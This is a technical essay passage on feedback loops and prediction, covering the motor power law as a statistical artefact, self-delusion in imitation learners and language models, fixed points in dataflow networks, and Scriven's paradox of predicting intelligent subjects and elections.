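where V is the speed along the path, R is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at that point, and C is a constant for the organism and situation. The exponent β is often near 0.33, though sometimes far from it. If it is ⅓, a bend with eight times the radius gets twice the speed.

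Most researchers take the law as evidence about how the nervous system or the mechanics of the body produce movement. Marken and Dennis Shaffer argued in *The Power Law of Movement* (2017) that it is a statistical artefact, which comes from treating a correlation between speed and curvature as a causal relation. The argument turns on an identity. For any smooth movement, the definitions of speed and curvature imply

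V = D^(1/3) × R^(1/3)

where D = |x′y″ − y′x″|, and x′, y′, x″ and y″ are the velocities and accelerations in the two directions. A researcher who regresses the logarithm of V on the logarithm of R leaves D out. If D is unrelated to R, the result is exactly ⅓. Otherwise, it differs from ⅓ by an amount that depends on how D varies with R.

In *The power law as behavioral illusion*, Marken and Shaffer (2018) defended their claim against two published reappraisals. The identity undermines the idea that curvature causes speed, since an observer computes both from the same movement. But whether it makes the law empty depends on D, which the identity does not fix. For example, a pen can trace an ellipse four units long and two wide with x = 2 cos t and y = sin t. At the sharp ends, the radius of curvature is 0.5 and the speed is 1. On the flat sides, the radius is 4 and the speed is 2. The radius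 is eight times as large and the speed is doubled, so the law holds with an exponent of ⅓, and D is 2 at both places.

If the pen instead traces the same ellipse at a constant speed of 1.5, the identity still holds, but D is 6.75 at the ends and 0.84 on the sides, and the exponent is 0. Both movements are geometrically possible, so geometry can't explain why people's drawings are usually closer to the first. We still need to explain why D varies so little with R when people draw, and the answer could lie in the muscles, the nervous system or the task.

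Marken and Shaffer use "behavioural illusion" for any relation that observers wrongly take as evidence about the mechanism behind behaviour. Powers's derivation applies only when a disturbance comes from outside, an action cancels it, and the gain around the loop is high. Speed and curvature are two measurements of one movement, and neither is a disturbance to which the other responds. The tracking experiments therefore don't settle the dispute about the speed-curvature power law. An experiment closer to Powers's would push the drawing hand with a known, varying force and check whether the exponent changed.

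## A predictor that treats its own guesses as evidence

A function learned from a record of an agent's behaviour can be used in the agent's place, by giving it the history so far and taking the action it predicts. Language models, which start out as predictors of human text, write this way. But if the agent acts partly by chance, the history has to include its past actions, and once the predictor replaces the agent, those actions are the predictor's own guesses. The function responds to them as it would to the agent's actions.

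### Two boxes

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives a minimal example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. Half the records read "left, prize" and half read "right, prize".

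A model fitted to these records predicts the expert as well as anyone could without knowing where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of ½, and once the expert has chosen, it correctly predicts a prize. Suppose the model now makes the choice itself and picks the left box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is there, because every record that starts with "left" ends with a prize, but the true probability is still ½. If it has to choose again before seeing inside, it chooses left again, as an expert who had chosen left would. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. More records wouldn't fix it, since the model already fits them perfectly.

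The cure is a different rule for updating beliefs. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the chosen box and o what the chooser sees inside. Ordinary conditioning gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

and treating the action as an intervention gives

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The notation do(a) means that something other than the expert's knowledge set the action. The second rule drops P(a | θ), the evidence that the choice itself provides about the prize. It keeps the last factor, because what the chooser sees depends on which box is open.

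Before the box is opened, the last factor is absent. Conditioning on "left" then gives the left box a probability of (½ × 1)/(½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1. The intervention rule leaves that probability at ½, so the model's predicted probability of a prize is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

The records alone don't show which rule to use. If a stagehand always put the prize in whichever box the expert pointed at, the records would look the same, but the model's guess would then determine where the prize was.

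### When results correct the mistake

In the two-box game, one look inside a box is enough to show where the prize is. Suppose the expert makes a mistake one time in ten, so the records include some frogs. After choosing left, the model expects a prize there with probability 0.9. If it finds a frog, it concludes under either rule that the prize is on the right.

Less informative results can leave the mistake in place. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. One arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best, and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If a model imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and treats that pull as evidence, the pull alone multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best, rather than arm 1, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A payout multiplies the odds by another 3, while a failure divides them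 by 3, which still leaves them at twice their original value.

| Result of pulling arm 3 | Change in odds, conditioning | Change in odds, intervention |
|---|---|---|
| It pays | × 18 | × 3 |
| It doesn't pay | × 2 | × ⅓ |

Under conditioning, even a pull that pays nothing doubles the odds in favour of the arm pulled. If arm 3 is poor and pays once in four pulls, as expected of a poor arm, conditioning raises the odds favouring it over arm 1 from 1:1 to 144:1, while the intervention rule lowers them to 1:9.

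Ortega and colleagues ran each rule three times for 20 pulls. With conditioning, two of the three runs settled on a poor arm, and one pulled arm 3 on 19 of the 20 turns although it paid only five times. With interventions, 14 of the last 15 pulls across the three runs chose the best arm. Three runs are only an illustration, but the table shows why longer runs wouldn't have helped conditioning. Much more informative observations would overcome the delusion, for example if the best arm paid 99% of the time and the others 1%. A failure would then divide the odds by 99, far more than the pull had raised them.

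### Where the intervention rule comes from

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, had derived the rule from a design problem. A designer has a suitable expert for every environment an agent might face, but doesn't know which environment it will be. The designer wants a single agent that behaves as much like the right expert as possible. Ortega and Braun measure the difference by relative entropy, the average number of extra bits needed to encode what happens if the code is based on the agent's probabilities instead of the expert's.

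If the designer averages this difference over the histories that the experts would produce, the best agent is an ordinary Bayesian mixture. It weights each expert by how well that expert accounts for all the actions and observations so far. This agent can behave like the earlier blend of "always heads" and "always tails", in which one random choice settled every later one.

Ortega and Braun illustrate the fault with a statistician who fits a model to one observation, then uses the model to simulate a second. She wouldn't add the simulated value to her data, because it contains no information that wasn't already in the model. But suppose the source she is studying produces a third observation in response to the simulated value. She then has to take the simulated value into account when she interprets the third observation, because the third depends on it, but she still shouldn't count the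 simulated value itself as evidence.

They then minimise the difference again with past actions as interventions, and prove that there is exactly one solution. The weight of environment m after t ticks is

vₘ ∝ P(m) × P(o₁ | m, a₁) × … × P(oₜ | m, earlier history, aₜ)

which contains a factor for every observation and none for the actions. To act, the agent draws an environment at random according to these weights and does what its expert would do. Ortega and Braun had named this the Bayesian control rule in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009). It is also known as Thompson sampling.

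The rule converges on the right expert only under certain conditions, because an agent may never take the action that would expose its error. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a lamp's second button does nothing has no reason to press it, and everything that happens with the first button fits the belief. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes such cases as steady states, in which an agent can remain deluded forever because the results of its best action agree with its false beliefs.

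### Training on the imitator's own histories

Ortega and colleagues propose teaching the imitator the intervention rule from examples by letting it act during training. After each choice, an expert states what she would have done in the same situation. Training moves the imitator's prediction towards her answer, but the imitator's own choice goes into the history and determines what happens next.

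In the two-box game, the imitator sometimes opens the left box when the prize is on the right. Among training histories that start with "left", half continue with a prize and half with a frog, so the imitator learns the correct probability of ½. The imitator's choices were made without information about where the prize was, so they are not evidence of its location. Ordinary conditioning on these histories therefore gives the same answer as the intervention rule. Ortega and colleagues prove this for longer interactions too.

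The method works only if the expert is present. A recording doesn't show what she would have done after a different choice, and a second recording that begins with that choice may come from a different hidden situation. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recordings alone, and more recordings would not solve it.

An imitator can learn from its failures even without an expert. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten settings of the code were the same in every game and the last five were random, but the experts always knew the whole code. The model learned the first ten and guessed the rest, then expected the lock to open. The relative entropy between its forecast and the truth was 1.3863. After the model trained further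 on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures, the relative entropy fell to 0.1773. Its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so it had mostly learned that its guesses could be wrong. This kind of training works only if the failures are marked. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text goes back into its training data unmarked, retraining will only confirm its errors.

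Douglas and colleagues also found that a predictor can be wrong about its own future choices. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. When players choose at random, two thirds of wins begin with a heart, because few players who start with a diamond go on to choose two more. A model trained on these games and told to play like a winner therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always choose two more diamonds and win if it started with one. Each round of retraining on its own winning games doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, and so on.

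### Small mistakes that lead somewhere unfamiliar

Imitators can also fail when nothing is hidden. A model that learns to steer from a good driver's records is trained mostly on observations from the middle of the road. If it makes a small mistake and drifts towards the verge, it gets observations that those records hardly cover, so it is likely to make another.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how the cost of an imitator's mistakes can grow with the number of steps. Suppose the imitator disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the imitator's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, the expected number of mistakes would be only Tε.

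They cite an example in which a model predicts a sequence from its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + ½

This happens if the model has to keep repeating a 0 or a 1 and accidentally flips it with probability ε at each step. After a flip, every symbol is wrong until a second accidental flip corrects the error. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 0.5 mistakes in 10 steps and 29 in 100. If the mistakes were independent, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 1.

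Their remedy, DAgger, lets the imitator drive, asks the expert what she would have done in each situation it reaches, adds her answers to the training data, and repeats. The extra cost then grows as uTε, plus a constant. ε is the error rate in the situations that the imitators reach during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If she can return the car to the middle of the road within a few steps, u stays small however long the drive is. But if one wrong turn ruins the rest of the journey, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

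DAgger and the training method for delusions both query the expert on the imitator's own histories, but Ortega and colleagues point out that they address different faults. Compounding errors disappear if the imitator predicts the expert exactly in every situation, but the two-box model does this and is still deluded. An off-road history is outside the histories the expert produces, whereas "left" is one of the most common histories in the records and misleads because the model, rather than the expert, has now produced it.

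### Language models that read their own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how a language model's earlier answers affect its later ones. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, so an error in that total didn't count against it.

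The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were. Three models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse as errors increased, so greater size didn't remove the effect. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training had rewarded these models for correct answers rather than likely continuations, or that the models worked out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the history. Deleting earlier turns helped the other models.

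In human text, a series of wrong sums is evidence of a careless writer, who will probably get the next one wrong too. A model that treats its own mistakes as the same kind of evidence will predict more of them, and will then make them because it outputs what it predicts. This resembles the delusion about the boxes, except that predicting more mistakes can cause them. The experiment doesn't show whether the models infer anything about a writer or only continue a pattern. The difficulty of each step may also matter, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models from the same family kept an accurate count when they only had to add one each time.

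An agent can also act badly when its beliefs are true. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models moving through grid worlds described in text. The models often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. When the researchers inserted the beginning of the reasoning from a different decision and then made the model act, its action followed the inserted text.

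### When an agent's own action is good evidence

Sometimes an agent should learn from its own choices. Suppose two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate, without communicating. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If a copy treats its choice as evidence about the other's, it expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting. If it treats its choice as an intervention, it assumes the other copy cooperates with the same probability q whatever it chooses. It then expects 3q points from cooperating and 4q + 1 from defecting, so it defects.

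*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defends the first way of reasoning, known as evidential decision theory, for agents that resemble one another. Causal decision theory supports the second, because neither choice affects the other. The paper's agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, and each of their hypotheses describes the agent and its environment together. An action can therefore change what such an agent believes about its environment.

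This needn't bring back the delusion about the boxes. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be the expert or someone guessing. After choosing left, it expects a prize with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. If it finds a frog, it knows it isn't the expert, and in later games it expects a prize half the time. The original model went wrong because it had no hypothesis in which its choices were uninformed. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an agent's predictions converge to the truth if its hypotheses give enough weight to the real combination of agent and environment.

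That condition is hard to meet, because the agent's hypotheses have to include its own way of choosing. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the choices of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, are harder to compute than any environment it considers. The paper examines a version that predicts its actions and observations together and finds it hard to guarantee anything useful about the sequence of actions.

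Current language models don't seem to predict themselves well. Blandfort (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things such as give in to pressure or misuse a tool, and compared their answers with what they did. The correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28. Training a model on the record of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour the model was predicting.

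## Machines wired to their own outputs: loops with one, many or no solutions

A model is part of a loop if its behaviour changes when it trains on a record of that behaviour. So is a person whose choice depends on someone else's prediction of it. Such a loop may have one consistent course of events, several, or none, even if every part is deterministic. The simplest example is a machine whose output goes straight back to its input.

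### With and without a delay

Suppose a machine receives a 0 or a 1 at each tick and emits the opposite, so aₜ = 1 − oₜ. A wire carries each output back to the input with a delay of one tick, so oₜ₊₁ = aₜ. Each output is then the opposite of the one before, and if the first input is 0, the machine emits 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. An electric bell works like this. Current in a coil pulls the hammer, which breaks the circuit as it moves. Without current, the hammer springs back and closes the circuit again.

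In this loop, the observation at tick 1 is 0. If only one observation is possible at tick t, then the only possible action is its opposite, which becomes the next observation. By induction, only one observation and one action are possible at every tick.

The argument also covers machines with memory and environments with a state of their own. Suppose the machine has state sₜ and follows the rules aₜ = g(sₜ, oₜ) and sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, oₜ), while the environment has state eₜ and follows oₜ₊₁ = v(eₜ, aₜ) and eₜ₊₁ = w(eₜ, aₜ). Given s₁, e₁ and o₁, the values at each tick determine the values at the next, so machine and environment together have exactly one history.

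Without the delay, the observation and the action at the same tick have to be equal. If the machine's rule is a = f(o), the observation must be a fixed point of f, a value that the function returns unchanged. A machine with no memory and inputs of 0 and 1 can follow one of four rules:

| Rule | Output for 0 | Output for 1 | Solutions of o = f(o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
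| Copy | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Do the opposite | 1 | 0 | none |

Every real wire has some delay, so a machine that outputs the opposite of its input is never in a contradictory state. It alternates like the bell, and the equation without time describes it badly. The copying machine's output depends on the wire's initial value, which the equation leaves out.

Engineers who build systems from components still need a rule for loops whose delay they want to ignore. Preoteasa and Tripakis (2018), in *Towards Compositional Feedback in Non-Deterministic and Non-Input-Receptive Systems*, discuss a problem with the obvious rule, which is to set output equal to input. Suppose one component may emit any value, whatever its input, and a second may emit any value except its input. The second should be a safe replacement for the first, since it never does anything the first couldn't. But in an undelayed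 loop, the first allows every value and the second allows none.

Preoteasa and Tripakis's remedy is to mark the looped input as unknown, apply the component, feed the result back and repeat until the value settles. A component that always emits 1 does so even when its input is unknown, so the loop settles on 1. If the component copies its input or does the opposite, an unknown input gives an unknown output, so the value stays unknown. They treat any loop that might not settle on a known value as a design error. Under this rule both components in their example fail, so the replacement no longer turns a working system into a broken one.

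### Which agents are safe in every loop

A designer who doesn't know an agent's environment might want a guarantee that the two will always have exactly one consistent course of events. Wilson (2025), in *On Decision-Making Agents and Higher-Order Causal Processes*, works out what this requires of a deterministic agent. At each step, an agent with memory m and observation o produces an action A(m, o) and a new memory, and the environment answers every action a with an observation f(a). The guarantee is that the equation

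o = f(A(m, o))

has exactly one solution for every memory m and every possible environment f. Physicists call a rule with this property a process function, and they use such functions to model time travel without paradoxes.

An agent has this property only if its action doesn't depend on the observation it receives in the same step. Suppose that, with the same memory, observation o leads to action a and observation o′ leads to a different action a′. Some environment returns o in response to a and o′ in response to a′. Both observations then satisfy the equation, so there is more than one solution, as with the copying machine. If o and o′ are the only possible observations, another environment returns o′ in response to a and o in response to a′, and there is no solution, as with the contrary machine.

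A lamp that lights at the same tick as its button is pressed therefore doesn't qualify. Connecting it to a person who sees the light and reacts a tick later still gives a loop with exactly one solution, because one delay anywhere in the loop is enough. Wilson in effect puts the delay inside the agent, which chooses its action from memory and only then receives the environment's response.

When several environments respond at once, a loop can have exactly one solution even with no delay in it. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat each receive a bit and return a bit in the same step.

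- Ann receives a 1 only if Ben returns 0 and Cat returns 1.
- Ben receives a 1 only if Cat returns 0 and Ann returns 1.
- Cat receives a 1 only if Ann returns 0 and Ben returns 1.

Each of the three machines can follow any of the four rules in the table, and each of the 4³ = 64 combinations has exactly one solution. If all three copy, they all return 0, and if all three do the opposite, they all return 1. Yet what each receives depends on what the others return, so none of them can go first. Wilson defines strategies of this kind for teams of agents, but leaves open whether they ever do better than strategies with a fixed order.

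### Kahn's least solution

In many computer systems, programs run at their own speeds with no common clock. They send each other symbols along channels, which store the symbols in order until the receiver reads them. In 1974 the computer scientist Gilles Kahn proposed a way to calculate what such a network does, including any loops. He assumed that every program is deterministic, waits for any symbol it needs, and cannot check whether a channel is empty. Each program then computes a function from input streams to output streams. More input may lengthen a program's output but cannot change what it has already emitted.

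Brock (1983), in *A Formal Model of Non-determinate Dataflow Computation*, gives the example of a network that computes running totals. One program reads a number from outside and a number from an internal channel, and emits their sum. Another program first puts a 0 on the internal channel and then copies each sum onto it. If Y is the stream of sums and IN the stream of numbers from outside, then

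Y = IN + (0 followed by Y)

where the plus sign adds the two streams number by number and stops when either runs out. Since Y is on both sides, the equation doesn't directly show what the network emits. Kahn's method is to start by assuming that Y is empty, put that into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. If the numbers from outside are 3, 1 and 4, the successive values of Y are:

- nothing
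- 3
- 3, 4
- 3, 4, 8
- 3, 4, 8 again, so the calculation is finished

For a network described by a function f, the general formula is

behaviour = limit of ∅, f(∅), f(f(∅)), …

where ∅ means that every channel is empty. Abramsky (1989), in *A Generalized Kahn Principle for Abstract Asynchronous Networks*, calls the claim that this describes the network correctly the Kahn Principle.

The limit is the least fixed point of f, meaning that it is a solution and that every other solution begins with it. Since f never retracts a symbol, each stage begins with the one before. Applying f to the limit gives the limit again, because each symbol a program emits depends on only finitely many symbols of its input. Let Y be any solution. The empty stream is a beginning of Y, so f(∅) is a beginning of f(Y), which is Y. The same argument applies to f(f(∅)) and every later stage, so the limit is also a beginning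 of Y.

If a program copies its input to its output, and its output is wired back to its input, every stream is a solution. The least solution is the empty stream, which matches what the program does: it emits nothing because it waits for a symbol that never arrives. A program that reads a symbol and emits the opposite also waits forever, and the empty stream is its only solution. If that program first emits a 0 without waiting, the least solution is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, as in the loop with a delay.

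Kahn's method gives the same answer whichever program runs faster. Abramsky notes that Kahn never proved that this answer matches what the programs do when they run. Nobody seriously doubted that they match, but later researchers found it surprisingly hard to prove cleanly.

### Two machines that differ only in a loop

Kahn's method works only if each program is a function. A program that can make choices its inputs don't determine can instead be described by a relation, which lists all the possible outputs for each input. Brock and Ackerman (1981), in *Scenarios*, showed that two components with the same relation can behave differently in a loop, so the relation isn't enough to predict what a component will do there.

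The following two machines are adapted from a pair in Hildebrandt, Panangaden and Winskel's *A Relational Model of Non-Deterministic Dataflow*. All the tokens they send and receive are identical. Machine A may take any of three options. Machine B has the same options except the one in the middle row.

| Option | Tokens emitted without input | Tokens emitted with input | Tokens emitted when the output is also the input |
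|---|---|---|---|
| Emit one and stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emit one, wait for an input, emit another (A only) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait for an input, then emit two | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Without input, both machines can emit no tokens or one. With input, both can emit one token or two. An observer who supplies the input and counts the tokens can't tell the machines apart, however often she repeats the test. But if a device copies every token a machine emits and sends the copy back to that machine's input, their behaviour differs. Machine A can emit a token, receive the copy and emit another. Machine B can emit one token and stop, or wait forever for a token, but it can't emit two.

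Hildebrandt and colleagues compare an even simpler pair, machine B and a machine that has only the middle option. Those two have the same relation only if the observer may stop counting before a run is complete. Machines A and B have the same relation even when every run continues until the machine has stopped or is waiting.

Brock's thesis contains a more elaborate example made from ordinary components, a network with two input channels. The network makes two copies of the first number on each channel, merges all the copies into one stream in any order, and passes on the first two. An eager version passes on each number as soon as it arrives, while a patient version waits until it has both. Because every number is duplicated, a second number always follows the first, so the two versions have the same possible outputs for every input.

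Now suppose a feedback loop multiplies each output by five and returns it to the second channel, and the first channel receives a 1. The eager network emits a 1 immediately. The loop then returns a 5, which may enter the merged stream before the duplicate 1, so the output is either 1, 1 or 1, 5. The patient network emits nothing until it has both 1s, and the loop can't return a 5 before then, so the output is always 1, 1.

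The computer scientist Robert Keller had already found that simple ways of combining relations give wrong answers for loops. Brock draws the stronger conclusion that no rule using only the relations can work. Such a rule would have to give the same answer for the eager and patient networks, so it would be wrong about one of them.

A record of the order in which inputs and outputs occur solves the problem. If each machine receives one token from outside, the possible records for A are "out, in", "in, out", "in, out, out" and "out, in, out". Machine B has all of these except the last. When the output is also the input, each token has to come out before its copy can go in. This rules out every record that begins with "in", so the only possible record with two outputs is "out, in, out", which only A has.

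Brock's repair, called a scenario, adds to the inputs and outputs only a record of which events had to come before which others. It rules out any combination in which an event would have to come before itself. If the patient network emitted 1, 5, the 5 would have to arrive before the 1 that produced it. Hildebrandt and colleagues mention a model by Bengt Jonsson that records complete sequences of events. It is fully abstract, which means that if two machines have different sets of sequences, their outputs differ in some surrounding network.

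Another repair is to treat each option as a separate function. Abramsky extends Kahn's principle to machines that follow one of several functions. The last column of the table gives the least fixed point for each option. Machine A is a set of three functions and machine B a set of two. The relation doesn't capture this difference because it doesn't show which outputs belong to the same option. Similarly, a record of an agent's behaviour omits the random number u that the agent used.

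An agent function whose histories include past actions records the order of events, so it differs between A and B. After emitting one token and then receiving one, A can emit another but B cannot. The anomaly also doesn't arise in networks whose components share a clock. *Network Algebra for Synchronous Dataflow* (Bergstra, Middelburg and Stefanescu, 2013) describes networks in which every component has a symbol ready to emit at the first tick, and calls their mathematics "rather simple and unproblematic".

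### A machine that defies predictions

Suppose a lamp has a slot for a card that predicts whether the lamp will next be "lit" or "dark", and the lamp does the opposite of what the card says. The lamp is deterministic, and anyone who knows how it works and sees the card can predict what the lamp will do. But neither card is true, because a true card would have to satisfy p = 1 − p, where p is 1 for "lit" and 0 for "dark". This is the undelayed loop that has no solution.

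Someone who writes her prediction in a private notebook can therefore be right every time. She can put the "dark" card in the slot and write "lit" in her notebook. She could also truthfully tell everyone else that the card will be wrong. But she can't put a true prediction into the slot, because the card is one of the lamp's inputs.

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) argued that keeping a prediction secret isn't always enough when the subject is intelligent. His subject wants to prove the predictor wrong more than he cares which option he gets. Suppose he values fish for dinner at 5, steak at 8 and a wrong prediction at 4. If he thinks the predictor expects steak, he gets 5 + 4 = 9 from fish and only 8 from steak. If he thinks she expects fish, he gets 8 + 4 = 12 from steak and only 5 from fish. Either way, he does best by choosing the meal he thinks she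 doesn't expect.

The subject also knows all the information that the predictor has about him, and has enough time and computing power to work out what follows from it. Suppose this information implies that he will choose steak, and that this is true. He can work out that the predictor expects steak, so he chooses fish. The prediction is then false, which contradicts the assumption. Scriven concludes that the predictor's information implies either a false prediction or none. He distinguishes this from the familiar problem of publishing predictions, where the predictor can still make a correct prediction if she keeps it secret, because here she can't make a correct one at all.

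Scriven considers the objection that a third person could watch both the subject and the predictor and predict the outcome. He replies that the subject may want to prove her wrong too, and may know what she knows. But if the only options are fish and steak, and one predictor says fish while another says steak, the subject can't prove them both wrong. With n options, he can be sure of refuting at most n − 1 predictors.

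Another objection is that something must cause the subject's choice. Scriven agrees that it may, and that we could identify the cause afterwards. He takes determinism to mean that such explanations exist, and his argument refutes determinism only if the word means that prediction is always possible in principle. He compares the result to Gödel's theorem, which shows that a mathematical system of a certain kind always leaves some true statement unproved, however much anyone strengthens it. More information makes new predictions possible, but a subject who also has that information can defeat those predictions too.

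The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the predictor and the subject can't both have enough time. Each has to work out what the other will do, so the time each needs depends on how much calculating the other does. Suppose each needs one step more than the other uses. If the subject has 100 steps, the predictor needs 101. To defeat the predictor, the subject then needs 102, so the predictor needs 103, and so on. For any amount of time one has, some larger amount would be enough for the other. But Scriven's argument requires a pair of amounts that is enough for both at once, and it doesn't follow that there is one.

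According to this reply, the predictor fails if she runs out of time before the subject does, but may succeed if he runs out first. If each runs a copy of the other's program, neither finishes, because each needs the other's result before it can produce its own. This is Kahn's loop of waiting programs, whose least solution is no output.

The card-reading lamp doesn't depend on anyone having unlimited time, so Lewis and Richardson's reply doesn't affect it. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2010), Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers explain what such cases imply by distinguishing predictors outside the universe from those inside it. If the universe is deterministic, an outside observer could in principle predict everything that happens in it. A predictor inside the universe may not be able to, because making a prediction is a physical event that can affect what she is predicting.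 Determinism therefore doesn't guarantee that one part of the universe can predict every other part.

This limit applies only when the prediction, or something that reveals it, affects the outcome. A person in the same room as the lamp can predict it perfectly as long as she keeps her notebook out of the slot. But a prediction can have an effect without anyone announcing it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer refuses to cover a driver because of his bad record. The driver realises the insurer expects another accident, drives more carefully, and may prove the insurer wrong.

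### Forecasts that come true when announced

Scriven thought his subject could also defeat predictions about percentages. If the predictor says the subject will choose from the first half of a list r% of the time, the subject can do so (100 − r)% of the time. This refutes a prediction of 60%, because he then chooses from the first half 40% of the time, but a prediction of 50% comes true. To refute every percentage, he needs a discontinuous rule, such as always choosing from the first half if r is below 50 and never doing so otherwise.

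Herbert Simon used the same kind of reasoning in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954) to examine whether a pollster can publish a correct forecast when voters react to it. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made a similar argument about social forecasts in general.

Suppose some voters support whichever candidate seems to be losing, so that announcing a vote share of p for a candidate gives her an actual share of

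r(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p

Suppose a candidate's vote share is 0.7 − 0.4p when a pollster announces a forecast of p. If he announces 55%, she gets 48%, so predicting a win makes her lose. If he announces 40%, she gets 54%. But p = 0.7 − 0.4p has the solution p = 0.5, so a forecast of 50% is correct even though voters react to it.

A correct announcement exists whenever the actual share r(p) depends continuously on the announced share p. The difference r(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1, so, being continuous, it must equal zero for some p in that range. (An actual electorate has a whole number of voters, so the result may differ from the announcement by a fraction of a vote.) The card-reading lamp has no solution because it has only two possible outputs and jumps from one to the other. An election can also have no solution if voters react to who is ahead. If the candidate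 gets 48% whenever the announced share is at least 50%, and 52% otherwise, no announcement is correct.

The pollster can calculate the correct forecast only if he knows how voters react. He might instead publish each result as the next forecast, which creates a loop with a delay. With r(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p, an error of one percentage point leads to an error of 0.4 points in the opposite direction, so the forecasts go from 55% to 48%, 50.8% and 49.7%, and approach 50%. If voters instead followed Scriven's rule, r(p) = 1 − p, a first forecast of 60% would make the forecasts alternate between 60% and 40% forever, even though a forecast of 50% would be correct.

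When voters prefer the likely winner, there may be several correct announcements. Suppose the actual share is

r(p) = 3p² − 2p³

An announcement of 60% then gives the candidate 64.8%, and one of 40% gives her 35.2%. Announcements of 0%, 50% and 100% all prove correct, so this electorate, like the copying machine, has more than one consistent outcome. A pollster who knew how voters reacted could choose the winner without publishing a false forecast.
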